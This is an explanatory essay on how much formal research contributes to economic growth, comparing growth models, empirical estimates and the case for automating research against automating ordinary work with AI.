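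The figure for engineering may be more relevant to formal research, because the paper's "research" category consists of professors and scientists, while programmers and engineers, who do much of the work in development, fall under "engineering". At 15 cents per dollar, engineers' pay would be close to what their work is worth to society. The company studies suggest a much larger benefit to others, but they measured R&D spending specifically, and most engineers and programmers do no R&D.

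The evidence on teachers comes from a study by Raj Chetty and colleagues. Lockwood said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that replacing a poor teacher with an average one for a year raises a class's future earnings by around $250,000 in present value. This is far more than the teacher's salary, which suggests that wages also understate the importance of work other than research, although the figure measures the value of better teaching rather than of more teachers.

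People in finance, by contrast, are estimated to be paid more than their work is worth to society, because some of their income comes at other people's expense. A trader who learns some news a second before everyone else can make a large profit, but the economy gains almost nothing from the price changing a second sooner. Lockwood and colleagues use an estimate that such income amounts to 1.4% of GDP, about a third of what people in finance earn.

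Lockwood called the estimates "pretty vague" in the interview and said that several sectors have none at all. One is entrepreneurship, which he left out of the paper although he suspects it benefits others too.

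## How growth models credit research, and how long a boost lasts

The highest estimates of research's value rely on an assumption from growth models that income per person would stop rising without research. Whether more research raises the growth rate permanently or only for a few decades is just as important, and the models differ on this.

### Solow: investment runs out

In Robert Solow's model, output per person (y) depends on productivity (A) and capital per person (k):

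y = A × k^0.4

The exponent, 0.4, is capital's share of income. Because it is below 1, each addition of capital raises output by less than the one before, as with the bakery's ovens. Suppose a country with a constant population invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Once the capital stock reaches four times yearly output (20% ÷ 5%), all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and income stops rising. Doubling the investment rate would eventually raise income per person by 59%, but then it would stop rising again.

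If A grows by 1.08% a year, as in the earlier example, income per person instead keeps growing by 1.08 ÷ 0.6 = 1.8% a year.

Solow didn't explain what makes productivity, A, grow. The economist Moses Abramovitz wrote in 1956 that the importance of productivity growth was "some sort of measure of our ignorance" (cited in Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*). Solow's model gives good reason to think that growth depends on productivity, but it doesn't by itself give any reason to credit research with productivity growth.

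### Romer: more researchers, faster growth

Paul Romer's 1990 model gives research the credit by assumption. Researchers produce new ideas, and they produce more of them when they have more existing ideas to build on:

new ideas per year = δ × R × A

In this model, the stock of ideas, A, grows at the rate δ × R, where R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Each researcher therefore adds the same percentage to the stock however large it already is. Extra research has a growth effect, meaning that it permanently raises the growth rate. If a million researchers raise productivity by 1% a year, two million raise it by 2% a year forever.

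Romer's formula doesn't fit the historical record. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Charles Jones (2002) counted the scientists and engineers doing R&D in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their number grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, an eightfold increase. By the formula, growth should also have risen eightfold. Instead, US income per person grew by 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.7% a year after 1970.

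### Jones: ideas get harder to find

In 1995, Charles Jones proposed a version in which the same research effort achieves less as knowledge accumulates. Economists call this kind of equation an idea production function. Jones (2021) writes it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* in roughly this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is σ in Jones and Summers's formula for the value of the next research dollar, so it is below 1 if researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β, which equals 1 − θ in that formula, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, a given number of researchers can achieve only an eighth as much growth after A doubles. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation is Romer's.

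The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Hence:

long-run growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to sustain productivity growth of 1%. The sustained growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers increases, not on how many there are.

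If a country permanently raises the share of its workers who do research from 1% to 2%, productivity grows faster for a while. (Strictly, every country near the technological frontier would have to raise its share too, because ideas cross borders. Jones points out that Luxembourg's growth doesn't depend only on ideas from Luxembourg.) Once the share settles at 2%, the number of researchers again grows only as fast as the workforce, and productivity growth gradually returns to its old rate. Output still stays permanently higher than it would have been without the increase.

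In Jones's model, research drives long-run growth, but doing more research doesn't make growth permanently faster. The share of workers in research can't rise above 100%, so research effort can't outgrow the population forever, at least while people do the research. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run productivity growth in the model is about 0.33%. Training researchers better doesn't avoid the limit, because each of them can spend only so many years in school.

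### Evidence that research has become less productive

The best-known evidence for a β above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one achieves. Between 1971 and the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, growth of 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

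They found the same pattern for crop yields, for deaths from cancer and heart disease, and for individual companies. Jones converts the results into values of β, assuming λ is 1. For computer chips, β is only 0.2, because the extra research effort produced an enormous increase in density. It is 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

The figure for the whole economy uses TFP growth to measure new ideas, so it can't distinguish between researchers finding fewer ideas and the economy getting less growth from each idea. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two using patents and confidential census records on American companies since 1977.

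They found no general decline in the first step, from research to ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. A company that increased its R&D by 1% got about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. Earlier studies had found falling patent productivity partly because they looked at publicly listed companies, which hold a shrinking share of patents. Weighting patents by later citations, or counting only breakthroughs, gave similar results.

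The second step, from ideas to growth, did not weaken within companies either. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first five years of the data and 3.7 points faster in the last five. Instead, the growth common to all patenting companies, whatever they had patented, fell after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now learn less from each other, perhaps because the largest ones have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas.

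Another explanation, from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), is that researchers have been short of equipment rather than of ideas to find. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* adds laboratories, computers and other research equipment to the equation, and finds that equipment and researchers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. With equipment included, the overall productivity of American research fluctuated around a constant average between 1968 and 2019.

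Both critiques rely on patents, which leave out trade secrets and most of the small improvements that companies make. A rising number of patents per researcher is also weaker evidence against Bloom and colleagues than it seems, because they define an idea as a percentage improvement. A constant percentage improvement requires more patents as the stock grows. Growiec and colleagues report that patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year, but applications as a share of existing patents, per researcher, fell by 1.3% a year. Romer's model requires the second measure to hold steady. Fort and colleagues do find that the national patent stock has grown faster over time, with large swings, but they acknowledge that this hasn't produced steadily faster sales growth.

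The size of a boost from more research depends on the combined effect of both steps, and that effect has clearly weakened. The dispute matters more for how long the boost would last. If the growing stock of knowledge is causing the decline, every future advance will make the next one harder. If the cause is weaker competition or a lack of equipment, governments and companies might be able to fix it, and a boost could last longer than a β of 3 implies.

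### What doubling research would do

Suppose new software lets researchers everywhere do twice as much, and their equipment keeps pace, so that research input doubles permanently. Suppose also that λ = 1, β = 3, and productivity was growing by 1% a year.

Growth immediately doubles to 2%. Productivity then rises above the path it would otherwise have followed, so ideas get harder to find sooner. If x is the ratio of productivity to its old path, the growth rate is 1% × 2 ÷ x³. Growth is back to 1% when x³ = 2, so productivity ends up 2^(1/3) times its old path, or 26% higher.

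Half of this 26% gain takes about 20 years, at which point x = 1.13 and x³ = 1.44. The ratio x grows at the difference between the new growth rate and the old one, which is 1% × (2 ÷ x³ − 1). So x³ rises each year by 3% × (2 − x³), which is 3% of its remaining distance from 2.

| Years after doubling | Growth rate with β = 3 | Gain in productivity with β = 3 | Gain in Romer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
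| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% | 22% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 172% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 26% | No limit |

The two models make similar predictions for the first decade. Whether the boost is permanent therefore hardly affects a ten-year forecast, but over a century it is nearly the only thing that matters.

Suppose instead that bookkeepers earn the same 3% of wages as researchers, or 1.8% of GDP, and become twice as productive. If bookkeeping and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, output rises by a factor of 2^0.018, or 1.3%. If investment rises too, the gain is 2.1%. That is less than a tenth of the eventual gain from research, although the two occupations have the same weight in a wage-weighted milestone.

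The bookkeepers' gain of 1.3% arrives sooner, but the research gain overtakes it in the second year, or in the eighth if discoveries take the average 6.5 years to reach the market. At a discount rate of 5%, the research gain is worth as much as an immediate and permanent 11% rise in productivity, or 8% with the delay. After discounting and the delay, the research gain is still worth about 6 times the bookkeepers' gain, down from about 20 times.

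The 26% gain is sensitive to the exponents. Doubling research eventually multiplies productivity by 2^(λ ÷ β), and Jones's 2002 paper gives plausible values for λ ÷ β from 0.05 to 0.33. At 0.05, the gain is only 3.5%. The exponents also affect how long a boost lasts. Jones calculates that if an economy's growth jumps from 1% to 2%, the growth rate takes 14 years to fall halfway back with β = 3, 41 years with β = 1, and 203 years with β = 0.2.

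In Jones's model, a one-year burst of extra research leaves no permanent gain, because it uses up discoveries that later researchers would have made and leaves them with harder problems. With β = 3 and 1% growth, the gain shrinks by 3% a year and is half gone after 23 years. This lowers the value of extra research but doesn't eliminate it. With β = 3, λ = 1 and their growth rate of 1.8%, Jones and Summers's formula gives a benefit of $6.4 for the next dollar of research, within their range of $3.7 to $11.4.

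All these comparisons assume that the researchers who earn 3% of wages produce all the new ideas. If founders, managers and factory crews produce many of them, doubling formal research doesn't double R, and the gain is smaller.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Baily and colleagues classify inventions by how long they raise growth, using three examples. One is the light bulb, which made workplaces safer and better lit. Productivity grew faster while factories and offices were installing bulbs, and growth returned to its usual rate once nearly all had them. Doubling bookkeepers' productivity would likewise raise growth only temporarily.

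The dynamo, which generates electricity, affected growth for longer than the light bulb because it led to other inventions, including factories redesigned around electric motors. Economists call the dynamo a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its effect on growth resembled the overlapping boosts from a series of inventions like the light bulb. The categories aren't perfectly separate, since demand for electric light also led companies to build central power stations.

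The microscope made research more productive, as did the printing press, the DNA sequencer and the corporate research laboratory, which General Electric set up in 1900. Baily and colleagues write that such inventions bring a "sustained increase in productivity growth" by making research cheaper. They argue that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

Whether the increase in growth lasts depends on the growth model. In Romer's model, a single new research tool, such as the microscope, raises growth permanently. In Jones's model, a tool that doubles research input has the effects in the table above. It raises growth only temporarily, but over decades it produces a large one-time gain in output. To keep growth one percentage point higher indefinitely with β = 3, research tools would have to improve by an extra 3% every year, doubling their effect about every 23 years.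 Trammell and Korinek (2023), who review models of advanced AI in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that automating research alone might or might not transform growth.

History offers some support for Jones's version. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without lifting US growth above its usual 2% a year for long. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides for a 2025 talk, Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest in the series. He calls this view pessimistic but possible, and also thinks AI could raise growth substantially over the next 25 years.

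### How much past growth the models credit to research

Jones has used his model to break down past US growth by cause. As in a TFP calculation, he subtracts the other causes of growth, but he attributes the remainder to ideas. He then splits the growth in ideas between the rising share of workers in research and growth in the total number of workers. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

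| Source of growth | Jones (2002): output per hour, 1950–93 | Jones (2021): GDP per person since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.09 | 0 |
| Education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | Not applicable | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and capital | Not included | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| More workers overall | 0.32 | 0.3 |
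| Workers moving out of production | −0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The sources of growth in the last two positive rows both work through research, since a larger workforce includes more researchers. Together they account for about 65% of growth in the first version and 50% in the second. Capital's contribution is tiny because Jones credits ideas with the investment they make worthwhile, as a growth theorist would.

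Only the 0.3 points from a growing workforce could continue indefinitely. The share of people in research can't rise forever, and neither can years of schooling. Past growth of 2% a year was therefore mostly a series of level effects that came steadily enough to look like a permanent trend. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) calls these forces "inherently temporary". If he is right, the world needs a new source of research effort just to maintain current growth, and automated research could be valuable even if growth never rose above 2%.

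However, the total credited to research in these tables rests on an assumption. Jones counts whatever growth remains after the subtractions as ideas and assumes that researchers produce all ideas, without identifying which inventions raised productivity or checking whether researchers made them. Research's share fell from 65% to 50% mainly because the later version includes two extra causes of growth. One is the larger share of people in work, which the earlier version left out because it measured output per hour.

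The other is better use of workers and capital, worth 0.3 points. That estimate comes from a study of how falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more talented people into the jobs that suited them. Jones says there is "a lot of uncertainty" about the number. If he had chosen 0.6, research's contribution would have fallen from 1.0 points to 0.7. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Baqaee and Farhi that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers shifting towards companies with higher profit margins, which would mean that research explains much less of the growth.

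The split between more researchers and more workers is also partly an assumption. In 2002, Jones set λ ÷ β at 0.27 because that value made the parts add up to actual growth. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) divided productivity growth of 1.61% by growth in research effort of 4.2% and got 0.38. In the 2021 version, Jones set the ratio at one third and calculated that the share of researchers must have grown 2% a year, much slower than the 3.6% he had measured in 2002 for the five leading countries. He acknowledges that the data can't determine both the ratio and the growth rate of the research share.

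Official counts of researchers covered less than 1% of workers in the five countries. Jones thinks the definition is "surely too narrow", since it probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. But the formula uses only the growth rate of research effort. If the number of uncounted inventors grew as fast as the number of counted ones, Jones's percentages would be the same whether official researchers had produced nearly all of the ideas or only a small part of them.

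## How much measured growth comes from formal research

Economists who use growth models attribute half or more of US growth to research because they assume that researchers produced whatever growth the other causes can't explain. Economists can also estimate research's contribution directly, by multiplying the amount spent on research by how much each dollar adds to output. This usually gives a much smaller share of actual growth.

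### An estimate of 20%

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimated formal research's contribution to growth in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They started from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the United States between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 0.8 points of that. The bureau attributes 0.2 points to company-funded research. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, because a study of federal budgets found that it caused about a quarter of TFP growth.

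Formal research therefore contributes 0.4 percentage points a year, which is half of TFP growth but only about 20% of growth in output per hour. Capital deepening accounts for around half of growth in output per hour. The two authors attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

As a check, they compare these contributions with spending. Capital deepening added about five times as much to growth as private research did, and by their figures the US also spends about five times as much on capital investment ($5 trillion a year) as on private research ($1 trillion). But $1 trillion is roughly what the whole country spends on research, and companies fund only about three quarters of it. The comparison also has a logical problem, because companies decide how much research to do based on what they expect to earn from it, whereas the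 BLS's 0.2 points consist entirely of gains to other companies.

### What the official figure includes

The BLS treats past research as a stock, much like a stock of machines. New spending adds to it, and old knowledge gradually loses its value. Then:

contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the stock ÷ last year's output

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the stock of private research grew from $2,677 billion in 2018 to $2,748 billion in 2019, at 2012 prices. The agency assumes a 30% return, so the extra $71 billion adds $21 billion to yearly output, or 0.15%. Research added an average of 0.24 percentage points a year to growth from 1990 to 2007 and 0.14 points from 2007 to 2019.

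The size of the stock comes from spending surveys, but the 30% is a judgement based on earlier studies of industries, companies and individual projects. If the true figure were 60%, research's contribution would be twice as large. In their company studies, Bloom, Lucking and their colleagues found gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points between the social and private returns. As a rough check, using those gaps instead of 30% would raise the BLS's 0.2 points to between 0.23 and 0.29.

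The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts only spillovers, the gains that go to companies other than the one that paid for the research, so its estimate should be compared with the gap between the two returns. The bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that statisticians already count researchers and laboratories among the inputs to production. When they subtract the value of those inputs to calculate TFP, they also remove the company's own return on its research. For example, a drug company's profit from a new treatment counts as a return on inputs, but if a rival studies the treatment and develops a better one, that extra gain appears in TFP.

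The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* points out that the total effect of private research includes both the company's own return and the spillovers. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database, implies that companies' own returns added a fairly small amount, about 0.12 percentage points a year, to growth in output per hour between 1988 and 2022. Including them raises formal research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.52 points, or 27% of growth.

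The main BLS figure also excludes public research. A separate BLS report on the whole economy, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy*, puts public research's contribution at just 0.05 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2016. This assumes a return of 10%, a third of the rate for private research.

The agency had little evidence for the 10% and relied mainly on one study of 16 countries, which found that public research raised productivity at least as much as private research did. Without that study, the agency might have chosen 5% to 10%, because so much university and government research has no commercial aim. It settled on the bottom of a 10% to 15% range. The technical note also mentions the Pentagon's part in creating the internet and federal support for the research behind shale gas. If most projects return almost nothing, the average depends on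 a few successes like these and is very hard to estimate.

### Evidence from federal budgets

Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well. To account for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reviewed the historical record of every significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, and picked out those that Congress had not made in response to the economy. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each of these changes, using data from 1948 to 2021.

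Total factor productivity (TFP) rises gradually after an increase in government spending on non-defence research, and the effect becomes statistically clear after 8 to 15 years. If the increase enlarges the government's research stock by 1%, TFP is eventually about 0.2% higher. Some of this gain is indirect, because state and local governments build more schools, universities and roads after the research budget rises. Without the indirect part, the effect is about 0.11%.

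Fieldhouse and Mertens used this estimate to calculate how much public research had added to TFP growth in American business.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Points from public research |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98% | 0.48 |
| 1970–89 | 0.98% | 0.25 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15% | 0.19 |
| 2010–21 | 0.87% | 0.19 |

Public research accounts for about 20% of TFP growth over the whole period. Epoch AI's estimate of a quarter comes from the May 2023 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper, which they revised in December 2025. The revision hardly affects the 20% estimate, since 0.19 points is still about 0.2.

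The estimate depends heavily on the years around 1960, when the space race caused huge budget changes. Excluding NASA leaves it about the same but less precise. The estimate also depends on how quickly research loses its value, which nobody can measure well. Different assumptions about that rate change the estimated effect from 0.11% to between 0.09% and 0.18%.

Fieldhouse and Mertens count defence research as contributing nothing, because they found no clear effect on productivity within 15 years. Secrecy may limit what other companies can learn from it, and most of the money goes to development. But their estimates for defence ranged from −0.13% to 0.20%, which is consistent with anything from harm to a large benefit. The research that led to computers and the internet may also have taken longer than 15 years to raise productivity. These are reasons to treat a fifth as closer to a minimum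 than a best guess.

Their results contradict the BLS's assumption that public research is worth less than private research. They estimate that an extra dollar of non-defence public research capital raises yearly output by $1.40 to $2.10, while an extra dollar of private research capital raises it by about $0.56. One likely reason is that 34 cents of each federal non-defence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. The economist Arnaud Dyèvre, using data on individual companies, also found that public research had two to three times the spillovers of private research.

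Epoch AI's total therefore combines a cautious assumption about private research with a high estimate for public research. The BLS's assumptions for both would give 0.18 points, less than half of Epoch AI's total.

### Research from other countries

These estimates compare American research with American growth, but other countries can use the same ideas. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) measures what happened in 69 other countries after the same kind of change in US research budgets. A funding increase equal to 1% of the federal research stock raised foreign TFP by about 1% after 12 years. The effect peaked at 1.8% in countries outside the OECD and at 0.7% in OECD members, where it later disappeared.

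Countries with few researchers of their own gained the most. De Souza and colleagues think these countries benefit by importing better machines, medicines and software, which they can use without understanding the underlying science. They can also skip older technology, as countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere. The US itself receives about half of the productivity gains from its non-defence public research.

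Gains abroad make American research more valuable to the world without changing its share of American growth. Foreign research, however, affects that share. If a German laboratory develops a better machine tool and an American factory buys it, some of the resulting growth may look like good management or learning on the job. The 20% estimate leaves out this contribution from foreign research, and none of these studies measures its size. If the US responds to foreign research as other rich countries respond to American research, the effect may be modest.

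### Comin's case for a small contribution

In *R&D* (2004), the economist Diego Comin estimated research's contribution from how much people choose to spend on it. He concluded that research adds less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, which is less than a quarter of the 2.2% average after the Second World War.

Companies keep starting research projects until the next one would only break even. Total spending on research should therefore equal the market value of the technologies it produces. The US spends only about 2% of GDP on non-defence research, so each year's new technologies can't be worth much to their owners.

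Comin argues that discoveries can't be worth vastly more to everyone else either. Other companies benefit from research by buying products that use it, such as faster machines. If these machines raised output enormously, buyers would pay a lot for them, inventors would make large profits, and more companies would take up research until spending rose far above 2% of GDP. Similarly, if each discovery made later ones much cheaper, research would become increasingly attractive, and its share of GDP wouldn't stay low.

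In the simplest version of the model:

growth of technology = (r − g) ÷ (m × a ÷ s − 1)

Here r is the return investors require (7%), g is the growth rate of output (3.4%), m is profit's share of the price (a sixth), a is capital's share of income (a third), and s is research's share of GDP (2%). With these values, technology improves by 3.6% ÷ 1.78, or about 2% a year. Comin assumes that a 1% improvement in technology raises output per worker by about 0.1%, so research adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. In the full model, the contribution stays below 0.35 percentage points even if research spending is 3% of GDP.

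Comin also had good reason to distrust earlier statistical studies, which had found social returns of 70% to 100%. With research spending at 1.6% of GDP, returns that high would mean research explained all TFP growth. But a well-managed company may do more research and also become more productive for other reasons. In some of these studies, the effect of research almost disappeared once economists allowed for fixed differences between industries. The later studies based on tax changes largely avoid this problem and still found social returns of more than 50%.

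The weak point in Comin's model is the link between what an invention is worth to society and what its owner earns. Patents in the model never expire, and Comin sets aside cases in which a manufacturer learns from a laboratory's work without buying its products. In practice, companies often make generic drugs and copy each other's designs. The break-even condition also can't explain public research, since universities keep studying physics even when it is unprofitable. Comin's figure is best read as an estimate of the part of research's contribution that people pay for, plus some of the rest.

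### Growth that depends on research indirectly

As the BLS acknowledges in its technical note, growth accounting credits a better machine to investment, not to the research behind it. The growth theorist's method, which divides TFP growth by the labour share of 0.6, also counts the investment that research makes worthwhile:

0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 points a year

This is 35% of growth in output per hour, up from 20%. Including companies' own returns raises it to 0.52 ÷ 0.6 = 0.87 points, or about 46%. Even if formal research caused all 0.8 points of TFP growth, its contribution by the same method would be only 1.33 points, or 70%. Better education and other causes of investment would account for the rest.

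The larger figures estimate how much growth would eventually disappear without research. They don't account for the cost of the extra machines and buildings, so anyone using them to value research should subtract it.

Learning on the job raises a similar issue. Some growth needs both an invention and years of practice, as with the aircraft workers, so the shares of growth that depend on research and on learning can add up to more than 100%. The 20% estimate measures only what research adds separately, and stopping research would probably reduce growth by more than that.

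The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives health research at the National Institutes of Health as an example of research that doesn't appear in measured growth. Counting longer lives would raise the value of research, but not its share of measured growth.

Some of these corrections overlap. If a company turns a university's discovery into a product, an economist may count the same growth twice, once for public research and once for private research. The BLS warns that growth accounting has no good way to handle this double counting.

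### Innovation outside formal research

Comin points out that Henry Ford's system of mass production, one of the most important innovations of the 20th century, wouldn't count as R&D. Neither would a consultant's plan for reorganising a company or a better method of accounting. The US rules that Comin quotes excluded research on management and even on "artificial intelligence and expert systems".

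Inventors working outside companies' research departments are harder to assess. Comin thinks that leaving out people like the young Bill Gates makes little difference, since companies with fewer than 25 employees did no more than 4% of industrial research in the late 1990s. But that figure includes only research that small companies reported, so it doesn't measure how much people invented without reporting any research. The European survey in which R&D made up just 55% of companies' innovation spending suggests that the missing part could be large.

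Epoch AI accepts that the data may understate research's effect but doubts that research explains most TFP growth, because TFP varies between countries and over time for many other reasons. The differences between countries are weaker evidence than they seem, because a country that is behind can catch up quickly by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, and management and the spread of knowledge can matter enormously for that. A country that already uses the best methods needs new ones to keep growing, though some new methods, such as mass production, come from factories rather than formal research.

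### Who improved the machines?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) might narrow down the possibilities by dividing TFP growth in American business into improvements in machines, improvements in people, and everything else, such as better organisation. TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. Capital received about 35% of income, so this added at least 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.3 points a year, enough to explain all TFP growth.

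Improvements in people and everything else together contributed zero or slightly negative growth. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the calculation already accounts for people spending more years in education. Jones and Tonetti say that today's graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

Machines also took over more tasks. If they had improved just as quickly but done only the tasks they did in 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. The remaining tasks, still done by slowly improving people, would have become bottlenecks.

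The result relies on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and other sources could explain up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points. The paper is also a preliminary draft. It provides evidence that machines are important, but not enough to rule out the alternatives.

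If the result is right, it counts against better management and pure practice as the main sources of growth, unless something else, such as capital going to the wrong companies, cancelled out their benefits. It doesn't show that the growth came from formal research, because the ideas that improve machines in the model could come from a laboratory, a mechanic or a customer's complaint.

Formal research accounts for most of the improvement in computer chips, since companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace. The same is probably true of many other machines, because most formal research spending goes to developing products. Improvements in farm equipment and machine tools may have come more from the people who used and repaired them. Jones and Tonetti's finding is therefore a reason to put research's share above 20%, but it can't show how far above.

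### A range for research's share

The table compares the main estimates with growth of 1.9% a year in output per hour.

| What the estimate includes | Points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers, using BLS assumptions for private and public research | 0.18 | 10% |
| Spillovers, with the higher estimate for public research | 0.40 | 20% |
| The same, plus companies' own returns | 0.52 | 27% |
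| Higher spillover estimate, plus the investment it makes worthwhile | 0.67 | 35% |
| Spillovers, companies' own returns and the resulting investment | 0.87 | 46% |

A range of 20% to 50% fits the evidence best. The 10% figure is right only if public research is far less productive than Fieldhouse and Mertens found, and it leaves out companies' own returns. Figures well above 50% are right only if formal researchers produced nearly all useful ideas, an assumption of growth models that nobody has shown to be true. The higher figures in the range are more relevant to what would happen if research stopped or sped up, because investment would change in response.

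Research accounts for about 3% of wages and a similar share of GDP, so even if it produces only 20% of growth, that is roughly seven times its share of costs. This ratio isn't the return on research spending, because a share of growth and a share of spending measure different things. If research produces 20% to 50% of growth, Jones and Summers's calculation gives a return of $2.7 to $6.7 per dollar spent on research, or $1.9 to $4.8 with their average delay before the benefits arrive.

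## Automating research compared with automating ordinary work

Research contributes more to growth than its small share of wages suggests, so automating it can look like an obvious priority. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think this popular view is wrong. As an example of it, they quote Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as writing that AI's impact on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

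Critics who deny that research would be the most valuable use of AI still accept that automating all formal research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they argue that anything able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and other jobs make up nearly all of the economy.

### The argument from elasticities

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is a comparison of output elasticities, which measure the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, so 1% more work of every kind raises output by about 0.6% if the capital stock stays the same. They put the elasticity for research at roughly a fifth of that, or 0.12.

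Erdil and Barnett also consider a much more generous figure, which assumes that research causes all TFP growth, though they don't believe it does. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the US economy, which would then imply an elasticity of around 0.3, still only half of labour's. Erdil and Barnett add that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and conclude that the most valuable thing to automate is whatever people are currently paid the most to do.

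These two facts are hard to compare directly because an elasticity compares equal percentages, and 1% of all workers is far more people than 1% of researchers. If AI makes everyone 1% more productive, the elasticities are the right comparison, and ordinary work matters more. If AI instead adds a limited supply of workers who could do any kind of work, the 20-fold difference in pay favours research, because a few workers can increase research by a large percentage.

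### Where should the AI workers go?

Suppose an economy has 100 million workers, 3 million of whom are researchers. It then gains 3 million AI workers, each as good as an average person in whatever job it does.

Adding 3 million automated workers to research would double its workforce. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would eventually be 2^0.3 times as high, an increase of about 23%. Adding the same number to other work would raise that workforce from 97 million to 100 million. With an elasticity of 0.6, output would be (100 ÷ 97)^0.6 times as high, an increase of about 2%.

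With 300 million AI workers, the two uses produce much closer results. If the AI workers do research, the research workforce grows to 303 million, 101 times its old size, and output eventually reaches 101^0.3 = 4.0 times its old level. If they do other work instead, the non-research workforce grows from 97 million to 397 million, and output reaches 2.3 times its old level with the same buildings and machines. Once investment has given the new workers as much capital each as the old ones had, output is 4.1 times its old level.

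The table adds the results for Erdil and Barnett's own elasticity of 0.12.

| Use of the AI workers | 3 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Research, elasticity of 0.3 | +23% | 4.0 times |
| Research, elasticity of 0.12 | +9% | 1.7 times |
| Other work, capital fixed | +2% | 2.3 times |
| Other work, capital catches up | +3% | 4.1 times |

Even with the lower elasticity, the first 3 million AI workers add about three times as much in research as anywhere else. But returns diminish faster in research, because the first 3 million double the number of researchers and the next 3 million increase it by only half. The ordinary workforce is so large that 3 million more workers hardly change its size, so the last few million AI workers add nearly as much there as the first few million.

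The table assumes that 0.3 is research's full effect on output. This favours ordinary work, because better methods also make new investment worthwhile. If the 0.3 leaves out the effect of that investment, the exponent should be 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and 300 million AI researchers would eventually raise output tenfold.

Other assumptions favour research. Nobody has multiplied the number of researchers by 100 in a few years, and the elasticity of 0.3 comes from much slower increases. Three hundred million new researchers would need laboratories and equipment, and many would repeat each other's work.

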